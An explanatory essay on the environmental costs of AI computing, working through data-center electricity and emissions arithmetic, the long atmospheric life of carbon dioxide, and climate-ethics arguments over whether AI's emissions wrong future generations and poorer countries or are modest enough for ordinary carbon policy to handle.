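# The environmental costs of AI computing: who bears them, and whether climate benefits can repay them

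## How AI's electricity use becomes a cost to other people

The environmental costs of AI computing are the emissions, pollution and strain on power and water supplies caused by building and running the computers that AI uses. Those computers need a lot of electricity, and much of the world's electricity still comes from burning coal and natural gas. This releases carbon dioxide, which warms the whole planet for a very long time, and other pollutants, which harm people near the power plants. AI companies and their customers pay for the electricity but mostly not for the damage, and many of the people it will affect have never used an AI system or are not yet born.

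The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, estimates that the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and expects them to use about 950 in 2030, around 3% of global electricity demand. Those totals cover all data centers, including those that handle email, video and bank records. AI is the fastest-growing part. Electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose by half in 2025, compared with 17% for data centers as a whole.

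AI systems use this electricity for training and inference. Training is the computation that produces a model, including experiments and failed runs. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) describes training as episodic, with large clusters of chips working for long periods, and inference as taking far less computation per request but happening on an enormous scale. Researchers increasingly regard inference as the larger part of the operating footprint. Agentic use adds to it because one human request leads to many successive model calls and tool calls.

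Both kinds of work take place in data centers, which are buildings full of servers and the equipment that powers, connects and cools them. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so cooling is a large part of the engineering. The IEA estimates that by 2027 one rack of AI servers, the size of a large refrigerator, could have the same peak power demand as 65 households. The largest data centers, called hyperscale, each draw tens of megawatts or more and serve a big cloud or AI company.

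### From chips to tonnes of carbon dioxide

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses energy. Energy is power multiplied by time. A laptop that draws 50 watts uses 50 watt-hours in an hour and one kilowatt-hour (1,000 watt-hours) in 20 hours. A thousand kilowatt-hours make a megawatt-hour, slightly more than an average American home uses in a month. A thousand megawatt-hours make a gigawatt-hour, and a thousand gigawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour, the usual unit for a whole country's electricity use. News reports often confuse power and energy. A "100-megawatt data center" can draw up to 100 megawatts, but the energy it uses in a year depends on how hard it runs.

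Getting from the chips to the emissions takes one multiplication:

*emissions = chip power × server overhead × power usage effectiveness × hours × carbon intensity*

Server overhead covers the memory, network cards, fans and power supplies in the same servers as the AI chips. Power usage effectiveness is the energy the whole site uses divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. A value of 1.0 would mean that cooling, lighting and power conversion used no energy. The ratio does not reflect how the electricity is generated, so a site with an excellent score can still run on coal. The last term, carbon intensity, is the grams of carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity.

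If the AI chips at a hyperscale site draw 64 megawatts and the rest of the server hardware adds a quarter to that, the computing equipment draws 80 megawatts. With a power usage effectiveness of 1.25, the whole site draws 100 megawatts. Running continuously for the 8,760 hours in a year, it uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, roughly the consumption of 80,000 American homes. At the US average of 341 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, generating that electricity emits about 299,000 tonnes a year.

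The figure of 341 grams is the 2024 value from eGRID, a dataset on American power plants, as reproduced in Climatiq's *Electricity supplied from grid* (2026). It includes small amounts of other greenhouse gases, converted into their carbon dioxide equivalent. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather used the same average to estimate the footprint of his own AI use.

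Real sites seldom match the example's steady load. According to the IEA, operators add servers gradually and often request a larger grid connection than they need at first. Multiplying a site's announced megawatts by the 8,760 hours in a year therefore tends to overstate its electricity use, at least in its early years.

The emissions estimate also depends on the carbon intensity used, which is usually calculated by dividing the emissions of all the power plants on a grid by the electricity they generate. The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, reports 1,537 million tonnes and 4,309 terawatt-hours in its *United States Electricity Profile 2024* (2025), or 357 grams per kilowatt-hour. The energy think tank Ember gives 384 grams for 2025. The counts cover different years, gases and plants. The example site would emit 299,000 tonnes by the lowest count and 336,000 by the highest.

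The power supply affects the result much more than the choice of dataset does. At the 2025 world average of 435 grams per kilowatt-hour, according to the IEA, the site would emit 381,000 tonnes. Hausfather estimates that largely clean power would cut emissions by roughly 90%, which would bring the American figure down to about 30,000 tonnes. These are all average emissions, meaning a user's proportional share of what the grid emits. Marginal emissions, the extra emissions that the user's demand causes, can be higher or lower, depending on which plants run more because of the data center.

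American power plants emitted 1,485 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, 4% more than the year before, according to EIA's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026). The agency names data centers, factories and a hot summer among the reasons that generation grew. But part of the rise in emissions came from burning more coal and less gas. Coal generation went up by 13% while gas generation fell, so the extra 58 million tonnes cannot simply be attributed to AI.

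The formula covers only operational emissions, those from the electricity a data center uses. Embodied emissions come from making its chips and buildings. Chip factories use a lot of electricity, often from fossil fuels, and etch wafers with fluorinated gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does. In two estimates collected by Schön and colleagues, embodied emissions made up 22% of the total from developing BLOOM, an openly published language model, and 11% of the total for Large 2, a model from the French company Mistral AI. The buildings usually account for only a few percent. The embodied share will grow as the grids that supply data centers become cleaner, because cleaner electricity at a data center doesn't reduce the emissions of a chip factory in Taiwan.

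### Why carbon dioxide is a long-lived harm

The soot and nitrogen oxides from a gas turbine leave the air within weeks at most once the turbine stops, but the extra carbon dioxide stays much longer. Popular accounts often give it a lifetime of about a century, a mistake that Archer, Eby and colleagues (2009), in *Atmospheric Lifetime of Fossil Fuel Carbon Dioxide*, trace to two meanings of "lifetime". The word can mean how long an individual molecule stays in the air or how long the concentration stays raised, and the second is what matters for the climate. A molecule may pass into a plant or the sea fairly soon, but if another comes out in exchange, the amount in the air doesn't change.

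The ocean absorbs most of the excess carbon dioxide, which reacts with carbonate dissolved in the water. This reaction makes the water more acidic and uses up its capacity to absorb more, so some of the excess is still in the air when air and sea reach a new balance. That takes 200 to 2,000 years, and in the models Archer and colleagues compared, 20 to 35% of the carbon dioxide remains in the atmosphere at that point. Reactions with calcium carbonate remove more over the next several thousand years, and the weathering of rock removes the rest even more slowly. An earlier review by Archer and Victor Brovkin, *The millennial atmospheric lifetime of anthropogenic CO2* (2008), found a wider range in published models, with 20 to 60% remaining for a thousand years or longer.

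Archer and colleagues also quote a rule of thumb from a 2007 climate assessment that half of a pulse of carbon dioxide leaves the air within 30 years, another 30% leaves within a few centuries, and the remaining 20% stays for many thousands of years. Of the 299,000 tonnes in the example, about 150,000 would still be in the air after 30 years and about 60,000 would stay for many thousands of years, although the AI models that the site trained or ran would probably have gone out of use within a few years.

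A tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming whether it is emitted early or late, so warming depends on the cumulative total of emissions. This is partly because two effects roughly cancel out. As the ocean absorbs more carbon, a larger fraction of each new tonne stays in the air, but each tonne added to the air traps less extra heat than the one before. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimated the warming at about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C.

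AI adds very little to warming in any one year, but the warming accumulates. The IEA projects that data centers of all kinds will emit around 350 million tonnes in 2035. At the IPCC's central rate, one year at that level would warm the world by about 0.00016°C. That is too small to measure, but cutting emissions the following year would not reverse it, and the temperature stops rising only when net emissions reach zero. Sea level responds more slowly than temperature. Even if warming stops at 1.5°C, the IPCC expects seas to rise 2 to 3 meters over the next 2,000 years, though it has low confidence in the exact figures. Economists put a money value on this long-term damage using the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of all future damage from emitting one more tonne.

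### Externalities and pecuniary effects

The British economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic account of such costs in 1920, with factory smoke among the examples. An owner deciding how much to produce counts the cost of wages, fuel and machinery, but not the harm done by the smoke. The factory therefore makes more smoke than it would if the owner had to pay for the harm. Pigou's remedy was a tax that adds the cost of the harm to the owner's expenses. Economists now use the word "externality" for a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it and is not reflected in its price. Pigou never used the word himself, as Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*.

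Carbon dioxide from a power plant that serves a data center is a clear example of an externality. The plant, the data center and the AI customer all agree to their part in the transaction, but a farmer in Bangladesh who suffers from climate change does not. Where a government charges power plants for their emissions, the price of electricity includes part of the cost of that harm, which reduces the externality by that amount.

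Higher electricity prices are a different kind of loss. Suppose that a new data center pushes the wholesale price from $40 to $44 per megawatt-hour, and that a nearby city buys a million megawatt-hours a year. The city's customers now pay $4 million more, and the owners of power plants receive $4 million more. The price increase transfers money without harming anyone's health or crops. Economists since Jacob Viner, who drew the distinction in 1931, have called this a pecuniary effect, meaning a loss to others that comes only through changed market prices and is matched at least partly by someone else's gain. The IEA notes that prices can also fall where a grid has spare capacity, because a large and steady new customer can spread the fixed costs over more sales.

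Public debate and some scholarship do not distinguish higher market prices from real costs shifted onto third parties. Faivre and Cen put rising water and electricity prices first in their list of AI's externalities because AI firms and users do not bear the full effects. That reason is insufficient for an ordinary rise in the market price, since every large buyer raises the price for other buyers. It is much stronger in one case they describe, where a utility builds lines and plants for a data center, the data center uses less power than forecast, and regulators let the utility recover the cost from all its customers. Households then bear a real cost because they pay for steel and labor used on someone else's project.

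Higher electricity bills and pollution are different problems that need different remedies. A hypothetical data center that buys wind power from a tight regional grid adds little carbon dioxide but may raise every bill in the region. Another that runs on its own onsite gas turbines may leave its neighbors' bills nearly unchanged while it pollutes their air and adds to global warming. A tax on emissions would mainly affect the second data center, while a change in how utilities divide grid costs would mainly affect the first. Higher bills are still a serious matter for poor households, but the objection to them is about whether the costs are shared fairly.

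### Who may bear the costs

| Who | What they may bear | When | Do they have a say? | Do they receive compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity customers on the same grid | Dearer electricity, largely a pecuniary effect; a share of the cost of new lines and plants | Now, and for as long as the utility is recovering the cost | Some, through elections and utility regulators | Rarely in cash; some regulators make data centers carry more of the grid's costs |
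| Neighbors of data centers and power plants | Air pollution, noise, pressure on local water supplies | While the site or plant runs; harm to health can last longer | Some, through permits, planning hearings and the courts | Local tax revenue and some jobs, seldom payment for ill health |
| People in other countries | Climate damage; pollution from mines and chip factories | Now and for centuries | None over data centers abroad, beyond what their governments can win in climate talks | Almost none |
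| Later generations | Further warming and higher seas | From decades to thousands of years ahead | None | No payment, though they may inherit wealth and technology that AI helped to create |

Some people think AI's emissions are unjust to future generations and poorer countries. Others think the emissions are modest and that ordinary climate policy can deal with them. Still others think AI will prevent more emissions than it causes.

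## The case that AI's emissions wrong later generations and poorer countries

The argument that AI's emissions are unjust comes from climate ethics. Philosophers worked it out for cars, flights and power stations years before data centers became a climate worry. Applied to AI, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Building and running AI systems emits carbon dioxide, which does serious harm to people who live later and to people in poorer countries.
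2. Most of the gain goes to present users and to the shareholders of AI companies.
3. The people who suffer the harm cannot consent to it or bargain over it.
4. Nobody compensates them.
5. The companies and their customers know about the harm and could avoid much of it at moderate cost.
6. It is unjust to do serious, avoidable harm to others knowingly and for one's own benefit, without their consent and without compensating them.
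7. So AI's emissions are an injustice to those people.

Step 6 is the moral principle, and the steps before it are factual claims. People who reject the conclusion usually dispute one of the factual claims. The argument can hold even if AI does more good than harm overall, so pointing to AI's benefits is not enough to answer it.

### Why a net benefit may not be enough

In his 2012 lecture *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, the philosopher John Broome divided moral duties into duties of goodness and duties of justice. A duty of goodness is a duty to improve the world, and no particular person has a right to its fulfillment. A duty of justice is owed to someone, who can complain if it is broken. In Broome's example, a surgeon kills a healthy visitor and uses her organs to save five patients. More people survive, but the surgeon has still done the visitor an injustice. On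 this view, an AI company cannot justify harming a farmer in Bangladesh by showing that its models help more people elsewhere.

Broome admits that he cannot say exactly where unjust harm begins, but he lists seven features of the harm done by rich people's emissions and thinks that together they make it unjust. The emitters cause the harm by acting rather than by failing to help. The harm is serious, and they do it knowingly and mostly for their own benefit. They pay the victims nothing, and they could easily stop. The victims do little comparable harm in return, unlike drivers in a traffic jam, who all delay one another.

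Most of this applies readily to AI companies. A company that contracts for gas-fired power knows what the plant will emit. It is less clear whether the company could easily avoid the emissions. Broome thought emissions were easy to avoid because in 2012 a person could offset a tonne, by paying for an equal cut elsewhere, for about ten dollars. At that price, offsetting the 299,000 tonnes a year from the 100-megawatt site in the earlier example would cost about $3 million annually, a trivial sum for a business of that size. But Broome conceded that buyers cannot easily be sure the cuts happen.

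Simon Caney's "Cosmopolitan Justice, Rights, and Global Climate Change" (2006) puts the complaint in terms of rights, and Miller (2008) recommends it as a good statement of the view that failing to prevent warming violates the rights of vulnerable people. For Caney, a right protects an interest important enough to put others under a duty, and a person's interest in not losing their home or livelihood to a changed climate is that important, whenever they live. This makes the argument harder to answer by pointing to a rise in average world income, because that rise does not protect the right of someone whose land is under water.

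In *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2011), Stephen Gardiner explains why people might continue the wrong even when they recognize it. Each generation can enjoy cheap energy and pass most of the harm to its successors, who cannot refuse or retaliate. Those successors then face the same temptation and a larger problem. Gardiner adds that people in this position have a motive to accept poor arguments that suit them. His warning is a reason to take extra care in checking the promise that AI will eventually offset its emissions, although the promise isn't false just because it is convenient.

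### Subsistence and luxury emissions

The claim about poorer countries owes most to Henry Shue. His *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993) separated several questions about a climate treaty: who should pay to prevent warming, who should pay to cope with the warming that happens anyway, what division of wealth would make the bargaining fair, and who may emit how much. Economists tend to answer the last question by proposing to cut emissions wherever it costs least. Shue objected that this ignores what people use the emissions for.

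Suppose a government caps emissions and sells permits at $100 a tonne. A family that cooks with kerosene and emits half a tonne a year owes $50. An AI company that makes novelty videos can easily afford $100 for each tonne it emits. If the family can't pay, the permits go to buyers who can, and the family goes without cooked food. Shue recalled in *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* that he devised the distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions in 1992 to protect people who could afford only fossil fuels from schemes that would price them out of energy.

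Emissions count as subsistence emissions if they serve a vital need and the person has no reasonable way of meeting that need with fewer of them. The rest range from useful to frivolous, so "luxury" is a slightly unfair name for many of them. The condition about alternatives makes it hard to classify AI's emissions by use alone, with a clinic's diagnostic tool at one end and joke pictures at the other. If the clinic's AI provider could reasonably run the same model on clean power, the emissions from running it on coal are not subsistence emissions, even if the diagnosis is vital. Very little of AI's carbon would then qualify, and the choice of power supply would be more at fault than the choice of use.

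Shue thinks the distinction still matters now that clean energy can be as affordable as fossil fuel, but he now applies it to energy as well as emissions. This extension to energy fits AI fairly well, because a data center that takes scarce clean power from a grid where households still depend on coal can leave those households without the energy they need, or with dirtier energy, even if it reports no emissions of its own.

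Shue's *Global environment and international inequality* (1999) bases its answer to who should pay on three commonsense principles of fairness. Those who gained by imposing burdens on others without their consent should bear extra burdens to make up for it. Those with the most resources should contribute most to a common effort. Where there is plenty to go round, everyone should have at least enough for a decent life. All three imply that rich countries should pay. They would imply the same for large AI companies, though a company founded a few years ago has far less past pollution to make up for than a country that has burned coal for two centuries.

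### How people have applied the argument to AI

In *Sustainable AI* (2021), the AI ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe distinguished "AI for sustainability", the use of AI for environmental or social goals, from the "sustainability of AI" itself. She argued that anyone who credits AI with environmental benefits should also count the environmental harm of developing it, and that sustainable AI has to be fair across generations and among people alive today. One of her examples was Google's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, whose training emitted an estimated 96 tonnes of carbon dioxide while, by her figure, about 600 million people had no modern electricity.

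The example is a weak argument about poverty. Those people lack power lines and money, and canceling a training run in a rich country would not have connected any of them. The emissions were also tiny by current standards, since the 100-megawatt site would emit as much in three hours. Her better point is that societies choose what to use AI for, and can ask whether a particular use justifies its emissions.

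Aurélie Halsband (2022), in *Sustainable AI and Intergenerational Justice*, argues that the debate about sustainable AI has become too narrow because it treats sustainability as a matter of cutting emissions. She starts from the imbalance of power between generations. Present people can help or harm later ones, who can do nothing to them in return, and nobody knows for certain what later people will want. Her main worry, however, is that AI systems advising governments on climate policy may hide a contestable assumption about how much future harm counts. The paper therefore supports the premises about power and consent but offers no evidence about AI's own emissions.

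The evidence about who gains and who loses is less developed than the moral theory. Schön and colleagues conclude that environmental harm from AI falls disproportionately on marginalized communities while the benefits go to a few well-resourced actors. Their evidence is a literature review and six interviews, which they describe as illustrations. It makes the conclusion plausible but does not measure how the harms and benefits are distributed. In *Sustainable AI and the Imperative of Global Distributive Justice*, the legal scholar Inês Neves (2026) considers rules that would apply beyond a country's borders, with responsibility shared among states, companies, international organizations and civil society.

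The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, raised the argument at the COP31 climate talks in Turkey on November 16, 2026, during the launch of a voluntary pledge on AI. "Claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now," he said (Borenstein and McDermott, *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*, 2026). He also said in the speech that "AI benefits must outweigh its growing costs" (eNCA, *UN climate chief warns of AI 'double-edged sword' at COP31*, 2026).

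Those are two different standards. Large enough savings would excuse the pollution if benefits only have to outweigh costs, but not if the pollution is an injustice, just as a surplus of benefits did not excuse the surgeon. Stiell was also speaking largely for people alive today, who he said should not have to accept higher bills, more pollution and deeper inequality in exchange for promises of a better future. Gardiner worries instead about present gains that bring later costs, though the same emissions could raise both complaints.

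Broome argues that someone who offsets a tonne of emissions by preventing another tonne has, on balance, added nothing to the air, so there is no climate harm to compensate. An AI company that prevented as much carbon dioxide as it emitted could use the same defense, provided that the cuts would not have happened without it. A forecast of such cuts is no defense, because the company's emissions are already in the air and the savings may never come. Stiell's statement is therefore well supported for promised savings, but less so if he also means savings that have already happened.

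### What international law says about later generations

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. Such opinions are authoritative but not legally binding. The court described present generations as trustees who should preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on. It held that states must consider the interests of later generations when carrying out their climate obligations.

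The court used intergenerational equity to interpret existing rules but said that it is not a standalone obligation under the climate treaties. The opinion did not give unborn people a right to compensation. The court also did not accept "polluter pays" as part of the applicable law, since no climate treaty contains the principle and states have not agreed that it applies directly between them.

States have a binding duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the environment, and the court confirmed that this duty covers the climate. States must use all means reasonably available to them, a standard the court called stringent. Each state's obligations depend partly on how much it has emitted and what it can afford, which favors poorer countries. The duty applies to activities on a state's territory, including the operation of data centers and the power plants that serve them.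 A government that let AI companies expand on coal power without assessing the consequences would find this duty harder to evade than the language about trustees.

### Later people will probably be richer

If average incomes grow by 2% a year, people in 2100 will be about four times as rich as people today. Economists cite this as a reason for the present generation to give less weight to future losses, because an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person.

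In *Utilitarianism and Climate Change*, Broome accepts the principle but doubts how widely it applies. Climate change may make later people poorer. Some of the losses also do not shrink as people get richer, since dying in a heat wave is as bad for a rich person as for a poor one. Even if average income rises to four times today's level, many millions of people could still be poor, and they are likely to live in the countries that warming hurts most.

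The objection weakens the argument that the duty of goodness requires large sacrifices, because the same money might do more for someone who is poor now. But it does little to weaken the claim of injustice. A factory owner who dumps waste in a rich neighbor's garden cannot justify it by saying the neighbor is rich. The objection also does not apply to the claim on behalf of people in poorer countries today, who are not richer than AI's users.

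### They will inherit the technology

A better reply for AI companies is that later people will receive something valuable in return. The economist Robert Solow set out the theory behind this reply in his 1991 lecture "Sustainability: An Economist's Perspective". He held that the present generation owes its successors the general capacity to live as well as it does, not any particular forest or mineral. If it uses up one thing but leaves a good enough substitute, they have no complaint. Philosophers call this weak sustainability. Defenders of strong sustainability reply that technology cannot replace some natural resources, perhaps including a stable coastline.

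Solow's view gives the objection some force. Knowledge can last for thousands of years, as carbon dioxide does. A drug that researchers find with AI's help may save lives long after the data center that ran the model has closed. If such benefits are large, later generations as a whole could be better off with both the carbon and the technology than with neither.

Later generations could have the technology without most of the carbon. The useful comparison is between AI on fossil power and AI on clean power, because later people need the chips and the research but don't need the coal. Broome makes a similar point about the whole economy. The present generation could emit less and consume more of other things, leaving its successors somewhat fewer buildings and machines but a cleaner atmosphere. This would make later people better off without making present people worse off. So even someone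 who thinks the inheritance is generous overall can object to its mix of capital and pollution.

Solow's standard is also more demanding than it may look, because only investment counts. Computing power used for vaccines may leave later generations something, but this year's advertisements probably won't. Solow asked why people who worry about future poverty don't worry even more about poverty now, a difficult question for both AI companies and environmentalists.

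The other weakness is that the inheritance may not reach the people harmed. AI's benefits go first to those who can pay for them, and a family that loses its farm to salt water gains little when AI shares rise. The Sentinel's *UN Climate Chief Calls for AI Industry to Embrace Renewable Energy* (2026) reports that Stiell also asked the industry to make sure AI's benefits reach developing countries. If they did, this objection would weaken the argument considerably, because it would no longer be quite true that nobody compensates the victims. At present, the objection mainly weakens the claim that later generations as a whole will lose from AI.

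### Different policies produce different people

Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is harder to dismiss. Every person comes from a particular egg and sperm. A large change in energy policy alters where people live, how they travel and when they conceive children, so within a couple of generations it changes who exists.

Broome imagines Sarah, a woman living 150 years from now in a world that unchecked warming has made worse. If the present generation had cut its emissions, other people would have been born and Sarah would never have existed. As long as her life is worth living, it is hard to see how the emissions made her worse off. Halsband points out that every innovation affects which people come to exist, so she does not treat this as a special problem for AI.

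Broome accepts that a whole generation's emissions do Sarah no injustice. He still thinks they are seriously wrong, because they make future people's lives much less good than they could have been. This reason applies even though different people would have lived without those emissions. Parfit similarly held that when the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived.

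For most climate policy this changes only the form of the complaint, but for AI it can also change the answer. If the complaint is that emissions make the future less good, AI's benefits to the future also count, and the answer depends on whether they outweigh the harm from its emissions. In *Climate Matters for Future People*, Paul Bou-Habib objects that Broome gives future people too little weight by applying only the weaker duty of goodness to them.

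One way to keep the claim of justice is to redefine harm. In "Past and Future" (2003), Lukas Meyer defended the idea that an act can harm people by leaving them below a minimum standard, even if they would not have existed without it. Broome objects that a duty to Sarah would make no sense, because fulfilling it would mean she never existed. But people can fulfil a duty not to bring about lives below the minimum, and if they do, nobody is left with a complaint. This argument covers people whom warming leaves destitute, but not those who are comfortable and would otherwise have been more so.

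The non-identity problem also does not apply to people who are already alive. A child born in 2026 may live into the 2100s, and by an earlier rule of thumb, half of the carbon dioxide emitted this year will still be in the air in the 2050s. That child and anyone now living in a poor country can complain of injustice in the ordinary way. The problem therefore weakens the argument somewhat for the distant future, but hardly changes its claims about the next 80 years.

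### One user's share makes no difference

In "It's Not My Fault" (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asks what is wrong with driving a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday afternoon just for fun. He considers a series of moral principles and finds none that clearly forbids it. Climate change will happen with or without the drive, and no storm or drought depends on it. Vance (2025), in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, describes this as the familiar claim that one person's emissions are a drop in the bucket. The claim applies even more strongly to someone asking a chatbot for a recipe.

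Broome replies by appealing to expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose every extra million tonnes of carbon dioxide causes one more flood, which destroys 1,000 homes. A single tonne will almost certainly change nothing, but it has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the flood, so its expected harm is a thousandth of a home, which is its proportional share. By Broome's very rough estimate, a tonne of carbon dioxide shortens people's lives by about four hours in total. A user whose requests take 100 kilowatt-hours a year, at the average emissions of American electricity, would emit 34 kilograms and shorten people's lives by about eight minutes in total.

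In *Climate Matters*, Broome wrote as though every bit of emission does actual harm. *Against Denialism* makes the weaker claim that a person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm. Part of his reasoning is that weather is chaotic, so a Sunday drive will lead to different typhoons a few decades later. They may be better or worse, but the added warming makes worse ones more likely.

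Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, objects that the same reasoning would forbid unnecessary breaths, which also release carbon dioxide. He adds that staying at home changes the weather too. Neither point seems decisive. Crops recently took the carbon in a person's breath from the air, so breathing adds almost no net carbon dioxide. Staying at home changes which storms occur, but it doesn't add the warming that makes storms worse on average.

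Chaos does complicate another of Broome's arguments, however. In 2012 he said that one person's emissions change the identity of only a few future people, so the non-identity problem gave individuals little excuse. If a single drive changes the world's weather within decades, it presumably also changes who is conceived in a great many cases. That problem would then apply to individual emitters almost as much as to whole generations.

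Other philosophers would drop the focus on individuals. *Climate Harms*, published in *The Monist*, questions the strength of the expected-harm argument and bases the duty to offset on the harm emitters do collectively. *Climate Matters Pro Tanto, Does It Matter All Things Considered* denies that a duty to do no injustice can support a private duty to offset. The dispute matters because Broome thinks cutting emissions is a poor way for an individual to do good. A few hundred dollars would do far more good if given to a tuberculosis charity, so without the duty of justice his case for private offsetting fails.

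For AI, the objection mostly means that the complaint should be directed at data center operators rather than users. At Broome's rate, the 100-megawatt site would take away about 136 years of life for every year it ran, a harm too large to call negligible. Its operator also decides where to build and what power to buy, while someone typing a question into a chatbot usually doesn't know which power plant will supply the electricity.

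## The case that AI's footprint is modest and ordinary climate policy can handle it

People who hold this position agree that AI's emissions do harm, but they don't think AI needs special rules or that its users should feel guilty. Andy Masley, a blogger and former physics teacher, took up the subject in early 2025 after people at parties kept telling him that using ChatGPT was terrible for the environment. Hannah Ritchie, head of research at the data site Our World in Data, reached much the same conclusion a few months later.

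### What a chatbot user adds

Masley estimates in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment* that an average ChatGPT prompt causes about 0.28 grams of carbon dioxide emissions, including a share of the emissions from training the model and making the chips. The average American emits about 150,000 times as much in a day, so Masley reckons that roughly 1,000 prompts would raise a person's daily emissions by 1%. In *A short summary of my argument*, he adds that reading a thousand 100-word answers would take six and a half hours. Someone who spent that time reading wouldn't be driving, so heavy chatbot use might even lower a person's emissions.

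Ritchie wrote in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?* (2025) that she had felt a bit guilty about using chatbots but stopped worrying after looking at the data. In *How much electricity does AI consume?* (2026), she put the electricity used by a hundred questions at about 30 watt-hours. The average American uses that much in just over a minute, counting each person's share of factory and office use.

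Despite these comparisons, a prompt may still do some harm, but at Broome's rate of four hours of life lost per tonne emitted, a thousand prompts would shorten other people's lives by only about four seconds in total.

Masley answers the common objection that small amounts add up by arguing that they produce a larger total but not a larger share of emissions. If chatbots cause a hundred-thousandth of each person's emissions, they cause about a hundred-thousandth of everyone's. Knowable Magazine's *Four ways to reduce energy use with AI chatbots* cites an estimate of 3.2 billion ChatGPT queries a day. At 0.3 watt-hours each, those queries use only about 0.35 terawatt-hours a year.

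However, AI-focused data centers used 155 terawatt-hours in 2025. Ritchie cites an IEA calculation that even ten billion fairly large queries a day would use only about 2% of that. Companies don't publish how they use the rest. Her best guess is that the largest share goes to AI that people hardly notice, in search summaries, social media feeds, advertising and translation.

Counting prompts therefore misses most of the electricity. Dividing all 155 terawatt-hours among the roughly one billion people who use AI every week gives 155 kilowatt-hours per person per year, as much as about 1,400 chatbot prompts a day would use. At the world's average carbon intensity, that electricity causes 67 kilograms of emissions, still less than half a percent of an average American's footprint. Masley and Ritchie are right about the typical user, but the margin is much smaller than it appears from per-prompt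 figures.

### Agents change the numbers

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, called the energy needs of typical chatbot use negligible "so far" in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. The qualification was sensible, because Masley's point about reading time assumes that someone reads the answers. In agentic use, nobody reads most of what the model processes, and a person can start several agents and leave them running.

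In her 2026 update, Ritchie imagines someone who gives agents 24 tasks a day at 100 watt-hours each. That comes to 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, or about 7% of the average American's electricity use, which she calls "not so negligible".

Masley has changed his figures too. He first lowered them, because newer estimates put a prompt at about a tenth of the energy he had assumed in the original version of *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*. In a July 2026 interview, *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually*, he said it would take between 200 and 1,000 prompts to raise a person's emissions by 1%. If it takes only 200, each prompt causes five times the emissions implied by his earlier rule of thumb.

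The month before, Masley had launched a calculator that also covers longer answers, described in *A plug for a tool I made*. It uses estimates from EcoLogits, a group more critical of AI's environmental impact than he is. Hausfather reports in The Climate Brink that the calculator gives about 459 watt-hours for an agent session with Claude Opus, a large Anthropic model. At the average carbon intensity of American electricity, about three such sessions would raise an American's emissions for the day by 1%. Masley still considers the question settled for chatbots, and he has good reason to when the use is ordinary chat.

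Some heavy users have worked out their own consumption. The software developer Simon Couch estimated that he uses 1,300 watt-hours on a median day, about as much as an extra dishwasher run (Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*). He accepts Ritchie's conclusion about chat but says use on his scale would make him think twice. Hausfather calculates that his own agents cause about 370 kilograms of emissions a year, or 2% of an average American's footprint. That is more than the saving Masley attributes to being vegan, which he has said does as much for the climate as forgoing a million prompts a year and which works out at about 280 kilograms. Hausfather thinks few people use agents as heavily as he does, though he expects such use to grow.

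### The same price for every tonne

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whether it comes from a cement kiln, an airliner or a power plant that supplies a data center, so economists usually conclude that every emitter should pay the same price per tonne. Suppose a steelmaker can avoid a tonne for $50 and an AI company can avoid one for $150. If both face a tax of $100 a tonne, the steelmaker will cut its emissions and the AI company will pay the tax. A rule that made only the AI company cut would cost it $150 for one tonne, enough to prevent three tonnes at the steelmaker.

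A carbon price also spares officials from judging which uses of AI are worthwhile. *Artificial intelligence underscores the need for carbon pricing*, from the energyprof newsletter, argues that a price reflecting the damage from emissions would give tech companies the information they need to decide for themselves.

Masley makes a moral case for the same policy in *toward environmental liberalism*. He imagines a group of Catholic environmentalists who propose to cut emissions by closing every other religion's places of worship, believing that nothing of value would be lost. Most people would object that climate policy shouldn't settle which religion is true, and Masley thinks it shouldn't settle whether AI is worthwhile either. He applies the same rule to factory farming, which he regards as a moral catastrophe, and won't say that a chicken sandwich is worse for the climate because the chicken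 suffered. He would have everyone cut their emissions to a common limit and choose for themselves what to give up.

Shue, by contrast, thinks emissions that serve vital needs deserve protection that luxury emissions don't. Masley distrusts talk of needs because almost everything in a rich country beyond basic food, shelter and healthcare is a want. That is a good reply to someone who would ban AI videos for the sake of the climate but keep going to the cinema, though a poor one to Shue, who was worried about people without the basics.

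Masley's per-person limit would protect a poor family that cooks with kerosene. The carbon tax he also favors would protect them only if the government returned the revenue. If everyone received an equal share, people who emit little would receive more than they paid in tax, which would remove much of Shue's objection to pricing.

The larger difficulty is that many countries, including the United States at the federal level, don't charge such a price. HeraldNet's *AI ought to pay a price for its environmental damage* (2025) called a global carbon tax the most efficient tool available but a political fantasy. Where nobody pays for carbon, treating all tonnes equally lets AI companies emit for free like everyone else. The principle explains how governments should deal with AI's emissions, but it doesn't show that they are doing so now.

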